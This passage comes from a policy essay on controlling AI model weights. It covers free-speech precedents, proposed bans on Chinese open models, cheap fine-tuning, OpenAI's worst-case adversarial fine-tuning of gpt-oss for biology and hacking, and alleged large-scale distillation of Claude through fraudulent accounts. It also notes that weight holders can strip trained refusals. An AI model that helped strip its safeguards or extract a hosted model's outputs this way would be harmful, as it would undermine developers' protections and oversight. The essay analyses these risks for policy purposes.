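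*Bernstein* is a weak precedent. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's decision aside, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel had also stressed that its ruling was narrow, and had not decided whether object code, the form of a program that machines run, counts as speech. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected, but accepted that national security could sometimes justify regulating it.

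Weights resemble object code more than source code. A developer chooses the data and the training method but does not write the individual values, and nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. Most people who download weights want to use them rather than find out what the developer thinks. But a file can contain speech even if nobody can read it. Nobody can read the bytes of a digital recording either, and the government could not require a licence for publishing one on that ground. Researchers also publish weights so that others can check and extend their findings, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with his program. The argument that weights are speech seems strong for a small research model, whose weights are part of a scientific exchange. It is weaker for a commercial model that the government wants to restrict because of what it can do when it runs.

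Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is an open question whether weights are speech, and proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections either way. If those protections followed *Freedman*, officials would face a short deadline and have to justify a refusal at a prompt hearing. A government that left out the safeguards might spend years enforcing a system that a court then strikes down, whereas including them would add little burden if they proved unnecessary.

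The burden of proof would be the hard part, because officials would have to show what a particular model adds to the danger. A judge would surely ask whether people could already do the same thing with a public model. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. A licence requirement for weights could fail in the same way if a foreign developer published an equally capable model while an American one was still waiting for permission. If officials could show that nothing comparable was public, it would help them that published weights can't be recalled, since courts are more willing to allow a prior restraint when the harm would be immediate and irreparable.

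### When the publisher is foreign

A licence requirement for publishing weights would bind developers in the United States, but the leading open-weight developers are in China. In July, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had started an argument in Silicon Valley about barring Chinese open models, and that the growing use of these models abroad worried officials in Washington. According to Tech Policy Press, administration officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on the models, which they presented as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models.

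Export law is poorly suited to banning Chinese models because it governs what leaves the United States or reaches foreigners, not what Americans take in. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what American companies could supply to it, but they could still download its weights. Commerce has a separate programme for foreign technology that threatens American networks, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. It could try to use the same power on companies that host Chinese models or build them into products. Individual copies would be much harder to find. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

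The First Amendment would also be at issue, because it protects readers as well as publishers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad, including a copy of *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for it. The government's best precedent is the Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court upheld that law largely because of the data the owner could collect on the app's users. That reasoning applies to a chatbot that runs on servers in China, but not to weights that an American company runs on its own computers, since using them sends nothing to the developer. For those weights, the government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to criminals.

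An industry campaign against the restrictions argued that open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses. Companies behind such campaigns often have an interest in the outcome because many build products on free models, but that does not make the argument wrong. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far in suggesting that open models should be exempt from rules on risk. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for mandatory safety testing of every model, wherever it comes from. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also rejects a ban but considers the national security risks too serious to ignore.

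Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence on China as well as what a model might do on one user's computer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold around the world. China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and gains customers who depend on it. The comparison is a stronger argument for offering those customers something better than for a ban at home, which would not affect a ministry in Kenya or a start-up in Indonesia. Another article in Just Security similarly argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The same objection applies to requiring a licence for publication in the United States alone, at least for models no better than those Chinese companies already publish.

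None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from posting its weights, but the Chinese government could. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020, while the American government was pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app, Beijing added recommendation algorithms like the app's. It could also add the weights of advanced models, and it would not have to face a court challenge like *Bernstein*. This would give up the influence that Sharma describes, so Beijing would need a strong reason, such as fear of misuse or a wish to keep its best models from rivals.

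The consequences would go well beyond China. *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what such a closing would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Models already downloaded would stay in circulation, but unless developers elsewhere published something better, the best public model would stop improving and each new generation of closed models would move further ahead of it. A Chinese export control could thus do more to preserve the value of an American one than any rule BIS can write.

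## Fine-tuning weights that are already public or leaked

People will keep the weights they have already downloaded, whatever Washington and Beijing decide about future releases. Fine-tuning those weights is the cheapest way to try to rebuild a controlled model's capabilities at a small share of their original cost, which the argument's second premise assumes is possible. Fine-tuning takes so little data and computing that a regulator would struggle to notice it, but the results depend heavily on the starting model.

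### Why adaptation is cheap

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Conventional fine-tuning adjusts every number in every grid. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W alone and learning a small correction to it. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and its formula is

W' = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W. Suppose W is 8,192 by 8,192, a realistic size for a model with 70 billion weights, and the rank (the width of B and the height of A) is 16. W then holds about 67 million numbers. B and A each hold 8,192 × 16 numbers, or about 262,000 together, which is 0.4 percent as many as W.

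Training starts with B full of zeros, so at first BA is zero and the model behaves like the original. As B and A change, the correction can alter all 67 million entries of W, but only by combining sixteen patterns. Hu and his co-authors guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only changes built from a few patterns. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices more than 12,000 numbers wide. After training, the software can add BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

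The main saving is in memory, because training software keeps extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and here it adjusts only B and A. For GPT-3 this cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one set-up, Hu and colleagues saved the correction as a 35-megabyte file, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. Someone who had adapted a public model could email a file that small to anyone who already had the original.

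LoRA reduces computation much less. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for programmers, estimates that LoRA takes about 67 percent of the computation of conventional fine-tuning. LoRA must still carry the error back through the whole model, but it skips most of the work of calculating changes to the original weights, which accounts for about two of the six operations per weight and token in conventional fine-tuning.

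Fine-tuning is cheap in computation mainly because it uses so little text. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 10 million, about a hundred books' worth, the rule gives:

original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The original training takes 1.5 million times as much compute as the fine-tuning. At the chip speed in the European Commission's example, the original training would take about 400 chip-years and the fine-tuning about two and a half chip-hours, or a little over one and a half chip-hours with LoRA.

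These costs exclude staff, failed attempts and the work of collecting good examples, which can easily cost more than the chips. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the research behind Hugging Face's guide, found that LoRA matches conventional fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed what B and A can store, as in anything resembling the original training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways, so equal test scores do not make the resulting models equivalent.

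### LLaMA, Alpaca and ChatBIT

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a link to download the model appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests. That June, two US senators complained to Meta in a letter published with the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved. The leaked copies were arguably never "published" under export law, because Meta had not lifted its restrictions on passing them on, but this made no practical difference to anyone who downloaded them.

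Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford announced *Alpaca*, a chatbot built on the smallest LLaMA model, which had 7 billion weights. The LLaMA models could continue a text but were poor at following instructions. The group used distillation on a small scale to improve this. They started from 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning on these took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

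Five students then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and covered everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts, and the judges had helped make Alpaca. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca seemed especially prone to stating falsehoods, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They soon took their public demonstration offline, citing its cost and inadequate content filters, but their data and training recipe were already public.

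The Stanford group credited Meta's release to researchers for Alpaca, so the model did not depend on the leak. But the leaked weights allowed people Meta had never approved to follow the same recipe. Within weeks, a Stanford graduate had published a LoRA version that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, according to the project's page. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) listed the computer's price as $55.

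Chinese researchers with military ties were adapting Meta's models too. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, the Academy of Military Science. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which they intended for gathering intelligence and answering officers' questions. Reuters also found a paper by two employees of a Chinese state aircraft maker on using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

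Meta's terms prohibited military use. The company said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had few means of stopping it once the weights were public. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, raised the same difficulty. It is unclear which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA; Llama 2 came out that July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* identifies it only as Llama-13B. If it was the original, its weights had become public only through the leak.

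ChatBIT is better evidence of intent than of military gain. The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but it did not explain how this was measured. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that models normally train on. That comparison does not show that the dataset was too small for fine-tuning, since Alpaca used only about half as many examples. Although her employer had published the underlying model, Pineau was right to doubt how much capability the researchers had added, because a small chatbot trained on military dialogues may have learned little beyond the vocabulary.

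### A thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides much better measurements. The researchers wanted the simplest way to reproduce the recent finding from OpenAI's o1 models that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They removed badly formatted questions and any that Qwen models could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest to cover many fields. A hosted Google model wrote the reasoning for each question.

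Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost roughly $20 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The researchers also added software that could insert the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning about a question. The model would then carry on and sometimes catch its own mistake. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and a set of PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

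| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With longer reasoning as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7 to 56.7 percent means 17 correct answers instead of 8. The model passed o1-preview in mathematics but stayed about 14 points behind it in science and well behind the full o1 in both. Some of the cost also moved from training to use, because a model that reasons at length needs more computing for every answer.

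Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Two of their results support this. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and brought no substantial improvement over training on the chosen 1,000. And by their own grading, only 53.6 percent of those 1,000 examples reached the right answer. If the model had been learning mathematics from the examples, it should have improved a good deal with 59 times as many, and so many wrong answers should have hurt it. It seems instead to have learned to work through a problem at length before answering. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same model, states without hedging that the capability was "latent in pretrained weights".

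### Building on Kimi

By 2026 companies were selling products built on other companies' open weights. On 19 March the American company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. A developer then found a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in the data that Cursor's service returned. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership.

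According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, up from 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. On a test of fixing software in several programming languages, the score rose from 65.9 to 73.7. Cursor reported these figures itself, and the comparison with its previous model does not separate what Cursor added from what Kimi K2.5 could already do.

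Building on Kimi K2.5 spared Cursor the original training run and the research behind it, but Cursor's own training used more computing than that run. A vice president of the company, quoted by Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the Kimi base, which means Cursor used about three times as much as had gone into the base. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor released on 18 May with the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's share was 85 percent, or nearly six times the base. Both models took far more computing than the fine-tuning that ran for 26 minutes on 16 chips. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the method as further training on a large body of code, followed by practice on simulated programming jobs, and says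 that the new model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI tools for lawyers, moved faster. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Davison, 2026, *Chinese startup unveils powerful open AI model*), and by 23 August Harvey had built its first in-house model, Tenet, on top of it. Harvey claims "state-of-the-art performance" on complex legal tasks and lower costs, according to Chen (2026) in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Harvey was describing its own product, and Chen's newspaper, the Global Times, belongs to the Chinese state, which has reason to celebrate an American company's use of a Chinese model. The timing is more informative than the claim, because Harvey had a specialised model less than four weeks after the weights were released.

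Few people could have done the same at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, they would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. LoRA reduces the extra memory that training needs, but the base model still has to fit in memory. Krywko (2026) notes in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that even Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

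In 2026 American companies were adapting Chinese models, two years after policymakers in Washington had worried about Chinese researchers adapting an American one. Governments can build on open weights as well. Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that downloading weights is one of the few realistic ways for countries that cannot train large models to have AI of their own. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres offering the necessary chips. Gomes also warns that being able to run somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one. The country still depends on whoever publishes the next model.

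### Eliciting a capability and adding one

Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, while adding a capability means giving it one it lacked. The distinction is not sharp, but the second premise depends on it. A rival can cheaply elicit the abilities a public model already has, but this helps only if the model is capable enough to begin with.

An early attempt to measure the gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked at improvements that developers make after the main training, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools, and asked how much more training would have had the same effect. If a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score after an improvement, and an unimproved model would need C' operations to reach that score, then

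compute-equivalent gain = C' / C

One of the survey's examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent as much computing as the original training. Most of the improvements in the survey had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent as much computing as the original training.

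Davidson and colleagues based these estimates on data from other people's papers, ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. More importantly, a gain on one test is weak evidence that a model's other abilities improved. Toolformer, for example, got better at arithmetic because it had a calculator. The most extreme case in the survey is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. Fine-tuning improved the model's ability to follow instructions as much as training it with more than 3,900 times the computing would have. That much extra computing would also have improved almost everything else, whereas the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to more than 130 times the computing on some other language tests and zero on many more.

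The developer of a closed model can use the same techniques, and usually does so before release. Cheap improvements therefore do little to close the gap between public and closed models, unless the closed developer has neglected them. They matter more to a control meant to deny one dangerous use, since a modest improvement may make a public model good enough for that use. An estimate of the lower bound of controllability for AI models should start from the best public model after competent fine-tuning, just as the supercomputer study allowed for upgrades. The fine-tuned model may score much higher than the results its developer published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people who have the weights can also often undo the safeguards a developer trained into a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model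 (MAIAM)*, conclude that tests of a released model reveal little about the versions that others will make from it.

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training software and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks. They trained it on specialist biology questions, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

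The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. Browsing contributed much of the gain. On OpenAI's own tests, the model beat o3, then one of the company's leading closed models, by one point on one test and scored lower on all the others. On tests by an outside group, SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that task.

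Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to string many steps together, neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Several other techniques each added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues found that the failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Training on security puzzles did not fix these weaknesses, and the model had already been trained extensively to work on its own.

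OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company was judging a product it wanted to release, though it did publish its methods and results. The researchers listed reasons they might not have reached the models' maximum capability. Their datasets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools they gave the model were simple. They did not try adding knowledge through further pretraining. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so those models may have been capable of more than the comparison suggests.

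Fine-tuning probably helped more in s1 because the base model's developer had left more undone. Nobody had trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at length, so a thousand examples were enough to improve it greatly. OpenAI had already done most of that training on gpt-oss, so fine-tuning could add little except where the model had been refusing requests or lacked a good browser. As developers train the models they publish more thoroughly, later users should find fewer easy gains, although they will also start with more capable models.

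Practice can evidently build a new ability from very little information if somebody pays for enough of it, so fine-tuning may add something fundamental despite carrying so little. In reinforcement learning, the model learns roughly whether each attempt succeeded, which is about one bit. Thinking Machines calculate that a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, far too little to hold a course in mathematics. But AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess by playing an enormous number of games against itself, with no outside information except the rules.

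Cursor's training of Composer looks like a modest version of this, and OpenAI's tests did not cover it. An adversary with a few million dollars reasonably represents a criminal group, but a large company or a state could improve a public model using several times the computing that went into training it originally. Public weights would give such a rival a head start, but it would still need a large supply of chips, which a government may be able to withhold. No government could ration the seven chip-hours used to train s1.

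## Copying a hosted model through its answers

Cursor and Harvey could build on Kimi because Moonshot had published the weights. A rival that wants the capabilities of a closed model can instead train its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. The closed model is called the teacher, and the rival's model is called the student.

### What the student learns from

In the original version of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At each position in a text, training tries to reduce

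loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the text is "The capital of Tanzania is" and each city's name is one token, the teacher might give 80 percent to Dodoma, 15 percent to Dar es Salaam and 5 percent to Arusha. If the student swaps the first two probabilities, the loss is 1.70, using natural logarithms. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. By then the student has learned the right answer and also which wrong answer the teacher rates as most likely.

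Hosted services normally return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outsiders therefore train the student to predict the words that the teacher wrote, and the loss at each position becomes

loss = −log q(w)

where w is the token in the teacher's answer. If someone asked about Tanzania a thousand times, the teacher would write Dodoma about 800 times, and the average of the second formula would come close to the first. Written answers can thus convey the same information, but it takes many more of them. Alpaca and s1 both learned this way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what most people now call distillation.

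The most useful text for training a student model is the reasoning that comes before an answer. The student learns little from the final answer to a competition problem, such as 204, but it can learn a method from the pages of working that lead to it. Many developers of closed models therefore hide the full reasoning from customers.

A teacher can also help without writing anything for the student to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data and to grade their own model's work during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has translated a large body of code into another programming language with every feature still working. The teacher can also set the tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation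 attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and that Chinese developers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for their models to practise on. The student finds its own solutions to such tasks, so the teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit what the student can learn.

### Why a control on weights misses it

The student's developer receives only text, not the teacher's weights. The developer calculates the student's weights on its own chips, usually starting from a model it already had, and the student may differ from the teacher in size and architecture. CNAS observes that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from thieves and disloyal staff, and that distillation bypasses all of these protections.

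Copying a hosted model through its answers also avoids export controls. CNAS noted in June 2026 that BIS did not treat a hosted model's answers as a controlled item, and the abandoned 2025 control-list entry for weights would have covered only exports of the finished student model. The obstacles were mostly restrictions set by the companies themselves. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

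### What it costs

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, gives a realistic size for the job. DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 examples, mostly with R1's help, and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an April essay by Anson Ho, assumes about 5,000 tokens per example, or 4 billion in all. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the rule for training compute gives

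6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the training software achieves 40 percent of that, one chip would need about 530 hours, which costs about $1,100 at $2 an hour. One chip doesn't have enough memory for the job, but sixteen chips sharing the work could finish in a day and a half. The total would still be low at a much higher rental price. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives $7.19 an hour as the late-November price of renting Nvidia's newer B300, and 530 hours at that rate would cost about $3,800. CNAS puts the R1 dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, which would raise the cost at $2 an hour from $1,100 to about $1,700.

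The answers can easily cost more than the training. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000, and a careful developer would also pay for many answers it then discarded. DeepSeek owned its teacher and paid only to run it. The $1,100 also leaves out the student's original training. Most of these students came from the Qwen2.5 family, which had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as in DeepSeek's dataset.

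Buying answers also appeals to a developer that is short of chips, because the American company's hardware generates them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The team asks a hard question once, keeps the answer if it is good, and can train on it as often as it likes.

### How much carries over

The table, from Ho's essay, gives the percentage of questions that R1 and four of its student models answered correctly on the same kinds of tests used in the s1 experiment.

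| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The largest student therefore does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1 but needs only about a twentieth of the memory. It reached between 87 and 97 percent of R1's score on each test. The smallest student reached 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of R1's score on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

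A comparison with s1 suggests that some of this was elicitation. DeepSeek trained a closely related Qwen model of the same size on 800 times as many examples. Its student scored only one to three points higher on MATH and GPQA than s1 did with longer reasoning, but 16 points higher on the harder AIME problems. The additional examples seem to have helped most where the base model was weakest.

Ho tried to estimate from evidence like this how much computing distillation saves. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models was worth several times their original training compute when judged by GPQA, and hundreds of times or more when judged by MATH. Ho distrusts figures that vary so much between tests, so he looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an American open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training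 on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. From this patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold across a broad set of abilities, but probably not ten-fold, which was roughly the gap between the leading American developers and some Chinese ones.

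He first cautions that small students lose abilities, and he would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. Students may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks, as the mini models do at recalling facts. The leading developers could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Finally, a model usually needs its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the student's developer must still build practice environments and pay for reinforcement learning.

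Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation reduces the computing it needs by a factor of four. It can build roughly what would otherwise have taken two-fifths of the leader's computing power. The second premise of the case against weight controls holds for the narrower abilities that a teacher model can demonstrate in text, where distillation can reduce the computing needed enormously. It holds only partly for general capability, and the rival still needs a great many chips. Ho adds that distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, since overtaking the leader requires finding something the leader hasn't.

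### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the companies had concentrated on programming, tool use and multi-step work. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

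CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, about 40 to 100 times as many as the models distilled from R1 were trained on. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, even its small share contained 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, so a campaign does not need millions of exchanges to be useful.

Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that the company had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion after they accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The White House, however, took up the complaint, and in an April memorandum its science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander",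 according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made much larger claims. It named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
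| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. Anthropic said Alibaba had collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models and had used Claude to help design new ones. The other two companies, MiniMax and SenseTime, allegedly bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors.

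These counts are poor measures of how much anyone learned. The periods differ, an exchange can be short or long, and some of the traffic had other purposes. Anthropic alleges, for example, that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, according to Anthropic, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its logs. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported the chip controls that it says its findings justify.

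The American government then backed the general charge on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The government technology publication MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

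An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. The agencies may have relied partly on what American developers told them, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

### A standard technique

Chinese officials had already given a fuller defence in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials raised the matter. According to one of the Americans, the Chinese officials called distillation a standard way of developing AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

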